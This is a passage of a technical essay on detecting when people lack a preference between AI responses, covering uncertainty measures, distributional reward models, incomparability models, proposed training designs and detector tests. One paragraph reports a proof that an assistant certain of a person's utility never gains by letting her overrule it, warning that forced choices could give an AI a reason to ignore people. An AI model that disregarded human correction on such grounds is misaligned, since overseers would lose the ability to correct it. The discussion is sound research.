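When people give scores instead of making choices, the developers also need to decide how large a change in score counts. The identical pairs can help because they show how differently one person scores two copies of the same text. The developers should also report how much of the scale each person uses, so that someone who scores everything 95 isn't mistaken for someone with firm views.

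Careful people can be very consistent when a question has a fairly clear answer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar pairs of AI responses were on a five-point scale. When they rated some of the same pairs again after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point.

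## Training a model to report a missing preference

An audit shows how settled people's answers are, but only on questions they have answered several times. A deployed system has to handle new people and new questions, so developers would also want a detector, a model that estimates whether a given person has a preference on a given question. Machine-learning researchers have several ways to measure uncertainty, but they designed most of them to show how far to trust a prediction, not whether a person has a preference to predict.

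### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and can be removed with more data, while aleatoric uncertainty is variation that remains however much data a model has. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) applies this distinction to human labels. Each annotator has some probability of giving each label, and averaging these probabilities across annotators gives the split for the whole pool. The split is aleatoric because collecting more labels does not change it. The model's uncertainty about the split is epistemic. If the pool is evenly divided, a model that predicts an even split is correct.

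Entropy is a common measure of both. For a choice between A and B, where A has probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The total entropy is 1 bit when the model gives A a 50 percent chance, about 0.47 bits at 90 percent, and zero when the answer is certain. Suppose one model assigns all its probability to an even split, where exactly half of the pool would choose A. Another model treats the pool as certainly unanimous, but gives each response an equal chance of being the one everyone prefers. Both models give A a 50 percent chance, so the total entropy is 1 bit in each case. That entropy is all aleatoric in the first model and all epistemic in the second, where a single answer from the pool would remove it.

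Neither quantity measures undefined preferences. Aleatoric uncertainty includes disagreement between people, which repeated answers can separate out. If π is one person's probability of choosing A, and p is the average of π over the pool, then

H(p) = [H(p) − average H(π)] + average H(π).

The bracket measures disagreement between people, and the last term measures variation within each person. If half of the people always choose A and half always choose B, the bracket is 1 bit and the last term is zero. If everyone chooses by tossing a coin, the bracket is zero and the last term is 1 bit. But people may answer at random because they are indifferent, are not reading, or have no ranking, and the last term is the same in all three cases.

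An undefined preference can also leave a model with no uncertainty about what the person will choose. If the man choosing between turbot and brill always names the fish the waiter mentioned last, a model given the order of the waiter's words will predict his choice perfectly.

Recent systems often have no separate way to represent a person who has no preference. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures epistemic uncertainty by the spread among several models' estimates and "preference uncertainty" by the spread among annotators' scores. An annotator without a preference would add to the spread among scores just as a careless annotator or one with an unusual opinion would.

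### Why simpler signals fail

The two models above show that a prediction near 50 percent can mean something other than a missing preference. A preference can also be missing when the prediction is far from 50 percent. Someone with no ranking of two responses may still pick the longer one 80 percent of the time, and a good model will then predict 80 percent.

Wang makes a similar objection to using the entropy of an AI system's outputs. Entropy is high when a system's probabilities are spread evenly over its options, which can happen because the options are equal or incomparable, or because the system lacks information.

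Disagreement among reward models can shrink with more data even when people have no preference. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty in reward models, the most common approach is to train several models with different random starting points, and sometimes different samples of data, and treat the spread of their scores as epistemic uncertainty. Suppose nobody has a ranking of A and B, and people who have to choose toss a coin. If each model learns from 20 such choices, the models' estimates of the share choosing A will typically miss 50 percent by about 11 percentage points. With 1,000 choices, they will typically miss by less than 2, so the models will nearly agree with each other.

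A language model can also state that a choice is hard. It may have learned from novels and philosophy books that people agonise over choices like the one Sartre's student faced. Wang accepts that a model could in theory learn to predict which choices people find incomparable, but doubts that anyone could collect reliable labels. Even a good prediction about people in general would not show whether the person asking has already made up their mind.

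### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues changed the reward model itself. Their distributional preference learning gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one number. In one version, each response has an average score μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that a person chooses A is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Another version gives a probability to each of several fixed scores, so the distribution can have two peaks.

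They tested both versions on a dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The reward model did not know which instruction a rater had followed. To measure how much this mattered, the researchers calculated

r² = variance of the average scores / (variance of the average scores + average variance within responses).

A lower r² means that more of the variation comes from something missing from the model's input. In the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 when the researchers combined them. The other version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The drop for the combined data shows that the method can detect a mixture of two instructions. The individual r² values are harder to interpret, because the two versions gave very different figures for the same data, and careless answers or missing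 preferences could lower r² too.

Siththaranjan and colleagues state that their method does not try to model uncertainty from limited data. The spread of scores it predicts for a response combines the effects of every kind of hidden context, so a wide spread is a reason to look more closely at the response, but it does not show that anyone lacks a preference.

The size of the spread is also ambiguous when the data contain only choices between pairs. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that multiplying every average and every standard deviation by the same number leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. If A averages 1, B averages 0 and both have a standard deviation of 1, people choose A 76 percent of the time. Doubling the averages and standard deviations still gives 76 percent. This ambiguity does not affect r², because the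 scale cancels, but it makes any fixed cut-off for "too much spread" arbitrary.

Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two extra labels per response, which record whether it passes a low and a high standard of quality. If the standards are set at 0 and 2, a response that passes the low one 84 percent of the time and the high one 16 percent of the time has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1. Pass rates of 69 and 31 percent imply the same average but a standard deviation of about 2. In their experiments on four datasets, the method predicted preferences better than the alternatives they tested.

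Even a reliable estimate of how much each response's scores vary does not show how many people prefer one response to the other. Suppose half of the raters are generous and score A and B at 5 and 4, while the others are strict and score them at 2 and 1. Each response's scores have a standard deviation of 1.5. A model that treats the two spreads as independent would predict that only 68 percent of people prefer A, although everyone does.

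### Predicting disagreement between people

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models to recognise pairs of responses where people disagree about which is better. They used two datasets in which at least three people had judged each pair. After they set aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, people disagreed in 39 percent of pairs in one dataset and 24 percent in the other.

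The researchers read samples of these pairs and categorized the likely causes of disagreement. Length was the most common, a factor in 38 and 44 percent of the disagreements. Unclear requests were a factor in about a fifth, and errors in the responses in 14 and 24 percent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than annotator mistakes. That is plausible for length, since Chen and colleagues found lasting differences in how much people like long answers. But because the classification is based on the content of the responses, it cannot show whether a person who preferred the short answer would have preferred it again a few days later.

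Ordinary reward models did no better than guessing at finding divided pairs. Zhang and colleagues measured detection by the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen agreed one, so guessing scores 0.5. When they took a small difference in reward as a sign of disagreement, their Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Models that predicted a distribution of rewards, and learned from every annotator's answer, including ties and the strength of each preference, scored between 0.58 and 0.65. Language models acting as judges also often missed the division. On one dataset, a judge named a winner in 74 percent of divided pairs and 73 percent of agreed ones. On the other, it did so in 57 percent of divided pairs and 65 percent of agreed ones.

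A score of 0.65 is modest, and it measures how well the model predicts disagreement between people. Such a model should flag a pair that divides people into two camps with firm opinions. It could miss a pair on which nobody has a preference, because people would seem to agree if most of them happened to pick the longer response. The method is still useful for detecting missing preferences, because a developer has to identify disagreement before ruling it out.

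Some evidence also suggests that different kinds of uncertainty need separate outputs and labels. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.785 for its aleatoric output when training included labels of annotator disagreement, and 0.523 without them. The epistemic output hardly changed. In a dataset where annotators could answer "unknown", the aleatoric output agreed moderately well with how often they did. This suggests that disagreement and the inability to answer often occur together but are distinct.

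### Learning from "I can't compare these"

A more direct approach is to let people report incomparability and train on that answer. Drago and colleagues extend the Bradley-Terry formula to four answers and several objectives. Let δ be the list of A's leads over B on each of d objectives. The four answers then have these scores:

- A is better: half the sum of the leads
- B is better: minus half the sum of the leads
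- Equal: α
- Incomparable: γ√d × (standard deviation of the leads) + β

The probability of each answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all four exponentials. The constants α and β set how readily the person gives the last two answers, and γ sets how strongly conflict between the objectives matters. With one objective, the standard deviation is always zero, so the chance of incomparability cannot rise with conflict.

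Suppose a traveller gives Lisbon 8 points for low cost and 4 for architecture, and Barcelona 4 and 8. Lisbon leads by 4 on cost and trails by 4 on architecture. With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, the formula gives:

| Lisbon's leads (cost, architecture) | Lisbon | Barcelona | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| 4, 4 | 94% | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| 4, −4 | 5% | 5% | 13% | 78% |
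| 7, −4 | 8% | 0% | 5% | 87% |

The formula distinguishes two equal cities from two with conflicting strengths. The last row is odd, however, because Lisbon has become much cheaper, yet the cities are even more likely to be incomparable. The model checks whether one option is better on every objective, and Lisbon still has the worse architecture. Most travellers would eventually choose Lisbon if its price kept falling. Developers could avoid the problem by treating each reasonable way of weighing cost against architecture as a separate objective. A large enough discount would then make Lisbon better on all of them.

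Drago and colleagues deliberately limit their model to conflicts of value. People may also decline to compare options because the request is ambiguous or they lack information. If those answers get the same label as value conflicts, the model will account for them with conflicts that don't exist. The four-way answer format described earlier would help keep those answers out.

Training is harder as well. Drago and colleagues prove that no model of this kind can have a training loss with the simple bowl shape that guarantees a search will find the best solution. They give a workaround for two objectives. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives can fit the same answers, so a developer could not tell which objectives the person was torn between. The only experiment is a small illustration in a simulated grid world, so the method has not yet been shown to work on long written responses.

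### What a forced choice conceals

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) explains what happens when the traveller is not allowed to say that the cities are incomparable. It assumes that she has two utilities in mind and combines them with a slightly different weight each time she has to choose.

Suppose her weight on cost averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. She chooses Lisbon whenever the weight is above 0.5, which is half the time. If Lisbon's cost score rises from 8 to 8.5, she chooses it about 62 percent of the time, and if it rises to 11, about 91 percent. An observer who assumes she has a single utility function would conclude that she makes mistakes, and that she makes fewer as Lisbon improves. But when one city is better on both counts, she always chooses it, because the weight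 doesn't matter.

Benavoli and colleagues conclude that forcing a rational person to choose makes her look less rational than she is, and they call current alignment procedures "flawed from the start" for this reason. They also prove that an assistant never gains by letting a person overrule it if it is certain of her utility and believes she makes errors. Forced choices could therefore give an AI system a mistaken reason to ignore people.

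One proposed alternative to forced choices is to let people select both options. In a simulation, a model recovered a person's two hidden utilities from 100 such choices among 60 options, apart from changes of scale that do not affect the choices. This shows that choices can contain the needed information if people have a way to express it. However, the simulated person never found two options exactly equal, while a real person who selects both may be indifferent. The argument also assumes that a person has several utilities, so it shows how forced choices could hide incomplete preferences, but not how often they do.

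Benavoli and colleagues treat overlooking small differences as a separate case because it is a limit of perception, not a conflict of values.

### Requiring every weight to agree

Wang proposes to represent a person's preferences with an ensemble, a group of models that evaluate the same options. Each model weighs the objectives in its own fixed way, and together the models cover the weightings that the person considers permissible. As in the multi-utility representation, the ensemble reports a preference only if all the models give the same verdict.

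For the same two cities, we can suppose that any weight on cost from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible, with the rest on architecture. The table gives each city's weighted total.

| Weight on cost | Barcelona (4, 8) | Lisbon (8, 4) | Lisbon (8.5, 4) | Lisbon (11, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.25 | 7.5 |
| 0.6 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Verdict | | Conflict | Conflict | Lisbon |

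A small discount on Lisbon doesn't settle the choice, so the original cities are not simply equal. If Lisbon scores 11 points for cost, it wins at every weight. If its cost score is x and its other score stays at 4, its lead over Barcelona is wx − 4, where w is the weight on cost. Lisbon therefore wins at every weight when x is above 10, Barcelona wins at every weight when x is below about 6.7, and in between the winner depends on the weight.

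Developers usually average the models in an ensemble, but doing so here would lose this information. At the average weight of 0.5, the original cities tie and the half-point discount puts Lisbon ahead, so the traveller would look indifferent.

The ensemble also predicts that bigger trade-offs need bigger improvements to settle them, which could distinguish conflict from an inability to notice small differences. If Lisbon leads by k points on cost and trails by k on architecture, it needs an improvement of more than k/2 points on cost to win when cost has a weight of 0.4. If the traveller has one weight and merely overlooks small differences, the improvement she needs should be about the same for every k. The comparison would be less clear if people also judge large trade-offs less accurately.

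Wang offers the ensemble as a concept and does not test whether anyone can build it. A developer might list the objectives for a holiday and ask about the weights, but it isn't obvious what the objectives are for a reply to a medical question, or who decides which weights are permissible.

### Too little data, or nothing to learn

Reward models trained on little data also disagree, so disagreement alone does not show that a preference is undefined. Wang stresses that an undefined preference differs in principle from an unknown one. Robust optimisation, an established method that also uses a range of weights, assumes that the range contains a correct weight, whereas Wang's ensemble has no single correct weight.

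The difference between an undefined preference and an unknown one shows up as data accumulate. Suppose one traveller finds every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 permissible, while another has a single weight of 0.52. At first, a model has only enough information to place each traveller's weight or weights between 0.3 and 0.7. In response to the model's questions, both travellers then compare Barcelona with versions of Lisbon at different prices, or say that they can't compare the two. Lisbon is better at any weight above 4/x, so each answer gives information about the weights.

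| Lisbon's cost score | Lisbon wins if the weight is above | Traveller with weights from 0.4 to 0.6 | Traveller with a weight of 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 0.62 | Barcelona | Barcelona |
| 7.5 | 0.53 | Can't compare | Barcelona |
| 8.5 | 0.47 | Can't compare | Lisbon |
| 9.5 | 0.42 | Can't compare | Lisbon |
| 10.5 | 0.38 | Lisbon | Lisbon |

The decided traveller's weight must lie between 0.47 and 0.53. Her preference about the original cities is still unknown, because the critical weight of 0.5 falls inside that interval, but a few more questions would settle it. For the undecided traveller, answers to the same five questions put the lower end of the range between 0.38 and 0.42 and the upper end between 0.53 and 0.62. Further questions would locate both ends more precisely without bringing them together, so the model would become more certain that she has no ranking of the original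 cities.

A detector should therefore keep two things apart: how wide a person's range of weights is, and how sure the model is about where the range ends. If l and u are the two ends, the probability that a comparison is undefined is

P(l < 4/x < u, given the person's answers).

The probability is near 1 when the range is wide and the model knows its ends well. When the model hardly knows where the ends are, the probability will be somewhere in the middle, and the model should ask more questions.

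None of this works if the travellers have to name a city every time. Suppose the undecided traveller picks a random weight between 0.4 and 0.6 for each forced choice. Another traveller has a true weight of 0.5 but misjudges it each time by up to 0.1 in either direction, with every error equally likely. Both will choose Lisbon 65 percent of the time when its cost score is 8.5, and their choice rates will match at every other cost score too.

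### A proposed training design

The following design is a proposal. Its main parts have precedents, but the combination is untested.

The data come from the same people answering the same questions repeatedly. For example, 500 people could each judge 40 pairs of responses in the audit's four versions over several weeks, with the same option to answer "equally good" or "I can't say". If ten people judge each pair, the study needs 2,000 pairs and yields 20,000 sets of four answers. Each person would also answer 20 questions that check for carelessness, some with two identical responses and some with one response that is plainly worse. At 50 cents an answer, this would cost about $45,000. Follow-up questions with a small improvement to one response would cost extra.

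Questions need to be reworded carefully because a new wording may change what people are judging. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare short routes taken by a simulated vehicle. Changing only the question, and not the rewards for the vehicle's actions, could change which route people preferred, although the effect was significant only in some settings. One wording might lead people to compare what each route has earned so far, and another to compare how well the vehicle is being driven. Someone with firm views on both would then seem inconsistent. Developers should test the wordings on pairs with an obvious answer. Training people to judge in a particular way had a stronger effect than changing the question, so developers should teach people how to use the answer format without teaching them what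 to prefer.

The detector could be a language model that reads the prompt, the two responses and a summary of the person's earlier answers. Fang and colleagues already use one shared language model with separate outputs for the average score and its variance. The detector would have three:

- Direction: the probabilities d that the person prefers A, prefers B or finds them equal, assuming that the person has a ranking.
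- Absence: the probability u that the person has no ranking.
- Carelessness: the probability c that the person gives an answer without considering the responses.

The carelessness output should depend on the check questions and the time taken, not on the text of the pair. Otherwise the model could classify every inconsistent answer to a difficult pair as careless, and the absence output would learn nothing.

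Training then looks for the outputs that make each person's whole set of answers as probable as possible. For four answers y₁ to y₄, the probability is

(1 − u) × Σₛ dₛ × Πₖ f(yₖ | s, c) + u × Πₖ g(yₖ | c, xₖ).

Here s is one of the three possible rankings, Σ adds over them, and Π multiplies over the four answers. The function f gives the probability of an answer from someone with ranking s. The function g does the same for someone with no ranking, whose answer may depend on the wording and positions, xₖ. The formula multiplies the probabilities of the four answers before adding up the possibilities because it assumes that one person has the same ranking, or lack of one, all four times. A model trained on each answer separately would learn only how common each answer is, and not which answers tend to come from the same person.

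A simplified example leaves out "equally good" and the effects of wording and position. Suppose that attentive people with a ranking always report it. Attentive people without one say "I can't say" half the time and otherwise pick A or B equally often. Careless answers are 45 percent A, 45 percent B and 10 percent "I can't say". Before seeing any answers, the model gives a 20 percent chance that the person has no ranking and splits the rest evenly between A and B. After four answers, the chance that the person has no ranking is:

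| Four answers | If 20% of answers are careless | If 5% of answers are careless |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| A, A, B, A | 5% | 10% |
| A, B, A, B | 22% | 70% |
| A, B, can't say, A | 77% | 97% |

An even split in a person's answers is weak evidence of a missing preference if the person is careless and fairly strong evidence if they are careful. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how careless the person is, which 20 check questions can't measure precisely. Someone who answers carelessly one time in five, and guesses right on half of those occasions, would fail two of 20 checks on average but could easily fail none or four. The model should therefore average its conclusion over the plausible rates of carelessness for that person.

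Easy checks also miss errors that even a careful reader overlooks. For some pairs, developers could point out a hidden mistake after the first round and ask again. If people who had wavered now answer consistently, they wavered because of missing information rather than a missing preference, and the training data should record that.

The formula counts replies to the follow-up questions as further answers. These replies help the model distinguish indifference from the lack of a ranking when someone has not consistently picked the same option.

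To test how consistent the detector's estimates are, developers could train ten copies, each on a different random sample of the 500 people, keeping all of a person's answers together. If every copy puts the chance that a person has no preference on a new question between 75 and 85 percent, the data support that estimate fairly consistently. If the copies' estimates range from 10 to 95 percent, the detector should report that it is unknown whether there is a preference. Collecting more data should bring the estimates closer together, whether they settle near 0 percent, near 100 percent or somewhere in between.

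The weakest part of the design is the function g, because someone has to assume how people behave when they have no ranking. If many of them follow a simple rule, such as choosing the longer response, they will give four matching answers and the model will wrongly report a preference. Varying the length, as in the audit, would expose that rule, but the developers would have to think of other rules before they could test for them.

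## Testing whether the detector works

Developers can't check a detector against a record of correct answers, because nobody can look up whether a person truly has a ranking of two responses. Researchers can get around this by designing cases in which the set-up determines the answer, or by finding people for whom several independent signs agree.

### A crossed test

The test should vary two things separately: whether the person has a preference, and how much the model knows about the person. This gives four kinds of cases:

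| | Model knows a lot | Model knows little |
|---|---|---|
| Preference present | A shopper who has bought the same coffee for six years, with her receipts | The same shopper, with only her age and region |
| Preference absent | A man answering a question about an invented policy, with 100 of his earlier answers | The same man, with only his age and region |

Ideally, the detector's estimate depends on the row and not on the column. Hiding the receipts makes the shopper's choice harder to predict, but she still has a preference.

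In practice, a model with less information will also be less sure whether there is a preference, so even a good detector's estimates will move toward the middle. Suppose half of the cases are of each kind. These could be the average estimates of the chance that a preference is missing:

| | Present, model knows a lot | Present, model knows little | Absent, model knows a lot | Absent, model knows little |
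|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good detector | 10% | 30% | 90% | 70% |
| Detector that only measures unpredictability | 10% | 80% | 90% | 90% |

The good detector averages 50 percent regardless of how much information the model has about a person. The other detector's average rises from 50 to 85 percent when the model has less information, because it counts unknown preferences as undefined. Researchers can't tell the two detectors apart if they test them only on people the model has plenty of information about.

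Paying participants allows a stricter comparison. Suppose red tokens pay $3 and blue tokens $2 for half of the participants, and the other way round for the rest. A participant who wants more money prefers the colour that pays them more. The researchers tell one copy of the model which colour that is, and tell another copy only that one colour pays the participant more. Both copies should report that the participant has a preference, but the second should add that it doesn't know which colour they prefer.

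Researchers can also use existing data to vary what a model knows. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys, played games for money, and repeated these measures two weeks later. The researchers then asked a language model to answer 150 survey questions as each person would, with different amounts of information:

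| Source of the answers | Share matching the person's first answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model given demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

A smaller model also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions reached 75.2 percent. For a crossed test, researchers could give a detector the demographic facts in one condition and the interview and surveys in the other. Its average estimate of how many preferences are missing should hardly change between conditions.

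A model could score above 79.5 percent. For example, if someone says yes 80 percent of the time, a model that always predicts yes will be right 80 percent of the time, even though that person will repeat an answer only 68 percent of the time. The 79.5 percent figure also combines missing preferences with carelessness and real changes of mind.

The games in the same study show that a model can have a lot of general information about someone but little about a particular preference. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants' choices differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21 on average. The model's error was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with the interview and surveys, while predicting the average choice for everyone would have given an error of 0.28. Participants' earlier choices predicted their later ones better than the model did, so at least some of what the model missed could have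 been learned.

### How the cases can mislead

A preference can look absent even when the experiment is designed so that people have one. Cason and Plott (2012), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method*, gave people a card that they could exchange for $2 and used a standard pricing procedure to measure what it was worth to them. The answers did not match the known value, and they had features that economists often cite as evidence against stable preferences. Cason and Plott traced the mismatch to people misunderstanding the rules. Under rules like those of the 1971 roulette-wheel experiment, a seller should name $2, but someone who thinks she will receive the price she names has a reason to ask for more. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019), in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*, broadly replicated the result.

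Researchers should therefore ask people to make simple choices between tokens rather than price them, and let them practise. But tokens are much easier to compare than two long answers to a medical question, so a detector could do well on tokens and badly on the material it is meant for.

Behaviour that has been stable for a long time is closer to ordinary life but harder to interpret. The shopper may have bought the same coffee for six years because the shop sold no other. Her purchases would be better evidence of a preference if she had kept buying it after the shop moved it to another shelf and put a rival on sale. Ghafouri and colleagues list four signs of a genuine preference: it stays the same over time, holds across equivalent wordings of a question, predicts what people do, and fits with related attitudes. These signs are not fully independent, since a person who remembers an earlier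 answer can show the first two without having a preference.

A consistent answer may also express a preference about something other than what the developer meant to ask. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while others take it to mean "emotionally supportive". She has a preference and will pass every retest, but her answers would mislead a developer who wanted to know which response people find supportive.

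Cases where the preference should be absent are hard to construct. People guess what an invented policy is about, so their answers may be consistent. An unfamiliar trade-off is more realistic, such as whether a distant town should spend a grant on its clock tower or on protecting a rare moss. Most people will never have thought about it, but a keen conservationist may know her answer at once. Researchers therefore have to check each person rather than assume that nobody has a preference because the question is strange. A single "I can't say" isn't enough to show that a preference is absent, because people decline to choose for several reasons.

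These checks can make the test circular. If researchers count a preference as absent whenever answers vary, a detector that predicts variation will get a perfect score, whatever the reason for the variation. To avoid this, they should keep some of the evidence separate. For instance, they could classify people by how they respond to a small improvement and to missing facts, then test the detector on the variation in those people's later answers.

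### Scores and baselines

Nobody can directly observe that a preference is missing, but researchers can check forecasts based on the detector's estimate. Suppose people with a ranking repeat their answer 90 percent of the time and people without one repeat it 50 percent of the time. If the detector gives a 75 percent chance that a person has no preference, she should repeat her answer with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 60 percent. Researchers can ask her again after the detector has made its forecast.

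The test should include new wordings and swapped positions, because someone who always picks the response on the left would pass every exact retest. It should also use people and questions that were not in the training data.

A detector is calibrated if its forecasts match what happens, so that people repeat their answers on about 60 percent of the occasions when it says 60 percent. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. If 86 percent of all answers repeat, a model that says 86 percent every time is calibrated and tells nobody apart. The Brier score also rewards distinctions between cases. It is the average of

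(forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the person repeats the answer and 0 if not, so lower scores are better.

Even a perfect detector would improve this score only slightly. Suppose 10 percent of cases are undefined and people repeat their answers at the rates above. Predicting 86 percent every time gives a score of 0.120. A detector that correctly identified who had a preference would predict 90 percent for those people and 50 percent for the rest, and would score 0.106, which is 12 percent better. A small improvement is therefore no reason to dismiss a detector. But a small study can't establish such an improvement, because researchers would need about 760 independent retests for a 90 percent chance of showing that even the perfect detector was better at all.

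Researchers should compare the detector with three simple baselines:

- **Item difficulty:** how often other people change their answers to the same question.
- **Response time:** how long the person took to choose.
- **Stated confidence:** how likely the person thought it was that she would give the same answer again.

The first of these can be hard to beat. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested 14 models that return a probability for each point on a rating scale. The models received short profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees and forecast how each would answer 68 questions about work. Every model's forecasts were worse than using the share of other employees who gave each answer. A statistical model trained on the same profiles improved on those shares by only 1 percent. The study tested forecasts of answers, not of whether people have preferences, but a detector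 that relies on similar profiles could easily have the same problem.

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) cites psychological evidence that people take longer to choose when their preference is weaker. The usual explanation, which *ResponseRank* (2025) also relies on, is that a person gathers evidence for each option until one is far enough ahead, which happens quickly when the options differ greatly in value. But someone who is indifferent and someone who can't rank the options should both be slow, and someone who clicks without reading will be fast. Developers would also have to start recording response times, since *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes that standard feedback datasets do not yet include them.

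If a detector cannot beat these three baselines combined, the developer might as well use the baselines, which are cheaper and easier to explain.

### How many alarms are false

A detector can be right most of the time and still be wrong in half of the cases where it reports a missing preference. Suppose 10 percent of cases are undefined, and the detector is right 90 percent of the time both when a preference is missing and when it is not. In 1,000 cases, the results would be:

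| | Detector reports no preference | Detector reports a preference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Defined | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Of the 180 alarms, 90 are false. There are nine times as many people with a preference as without one, so a small error rate among them produces as many false alarms as there are correct ones. The detector is much more reliable when it reports that someone has a preference, because only 10 of those 820 people lack one.

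The share of correct alarms depends heavily on how common undefined preferences are. With the same detector, 22 percent of alarms are correct if 3 percent of cases are undefined, 79 percent if 30 percent are, and 90 percent if half are. Half the cases in the crossed test are undefined, so a developer who quoted its results directly would claim that nine alarms in ten are correct, when the figure in use could be closer to two in ten. The 3 percent rate is about how often people in Nielsen and Rigotti's main sample said they couldn't rank two gambles. Nobody has a good estimate for AI responses, so developers should report the share of correct alarms for a range of plausible rates.

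A stricter cut-off would help. For nine in ten alarms to be correct when 10 percent of cases are undefined, a detector that still finds 90 percent of those cases must raise false alarms for only about 1 percent of people who have a preference. The developer could also follow each alarm with a second check. If that check is also right 90 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent of the detector's, it will confirm 81 of every 90 correct alarms and only 9 of every 90 false ones. But the same confusing question may well cause both to make a mistake.

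### Why simulated people are weak test subjects

Collecting all these answers from real people is slow and expensive. Developers could have a language model simulate the participants, since it can answer a question any number of times, but the stability of its answers depends on the model and its settings. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) gave several models the same respondent profiles ten times. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored about 0.97 on one survey question, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60. A detector might conclude that the people GPT-5.4-mini simulated had fewer settled opinions, although the profiles were identical.

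Simulated people's answers are also too predictable from their politics. In a November 2026 study, Bang and colleagues gave three models the demographic and political profiles of real respondents to American surveys. The simulated answers to unrelated questions, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's answers. Party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the simulated answers as in the real ones.

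Developers often try to make such populations more varied by raising the randomness of the model's output, telling it to avoid stereotypes, or adding a life story. Bang and colleagues found that these methods worked mainly by making each simulated person less consistent. On one model, Qwen, the reliability of the answers fell to between 33 and 59 percent of that of real people over ten days. These simulated people switched sides on an issue in 14.9 to 18.1 percent of cases, compared with 8.1 percent for real people. A detector tested on them would find many missing preferences that came from the model's randomness settings.

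Bang and colleagues proposed a better method, which gives each simulated person fixed values and fixed departures from their party's position. On Qwen, this brought reliability to 95 percent of the human level and side-switching to 7.4 percent. But the method assumes that people who rarely follow politics have unusual, stable opinions, which is one side of the old dispute between Converse and his critics. A simulation that gives everyone an opinion from the start can't show whether a detector recognises people without one.

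Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, compared individuals more directly. For each of 14,000 people in a European survey, they described the person's circumstances and values to two models and asked the models 15 attitude questions the person had already answered. Relative to the variation in real people's answers, the profile accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the simulated answers as in the real ones. The simulated answers had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28 with the matching person's answers. The models mostly gave the answer typical of the profile.

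Repeating the questions did not restore the missing individual differences. When Suchecki and Florès asked one of the models the same questions three times, the variation in its answers was only 12 percent of the variation among real people that the profile left unexplained. A detector needs that unexplained variation, because two people with the same profile may differ in whether they have a view at all.

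More information about each person reduces these problems but does not remove them. In Park and colleagues' study, the average correlation between pairs of survey answers was 0.12 for real people, 0.36 for simulations based on demographic facts, and 0.21 for those based on interviews and surveys. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) audited 37 models on the Lithuanian survey and found that a simple classifier could separate each model's answers from real ones almost perfectly. The best model also did no better overall than a statistical procedure without a language model.

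Simulation is still useful for checking the analysis. Researchers can write a short program that simulates people, 40 percent with firm views and 60 percent who answer by coin toss, then see whether their software recovers those shares. If it does, the software works for people who behave like the simulated ones.

### People who answered seven times

Some suitable human data already exist. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI assistants notice that a user's preferences have changed. Its users are simulated, but to make them realistic the researchers followed 160 real people for 13 weeks. In each of seven surveys, participants rated 52 everyday preferences, such as spicy food and competitive environments, on a seven-point scale. In all but the last, they also forecast their later ratings. They also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks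 and rated six preferences it might affect. At the next survey, they reported whether they had done it and rated the six again. The dataset contains 83,024 ratings.

Seven ratings can reveal patterns that two would miss:

| Seven ratings by one person | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 6, 6, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6 | A settled preference |
| 2, 2, 2, 6, 6, 6, 6 | A change of mind, especially if something relevant happened after the third survey |
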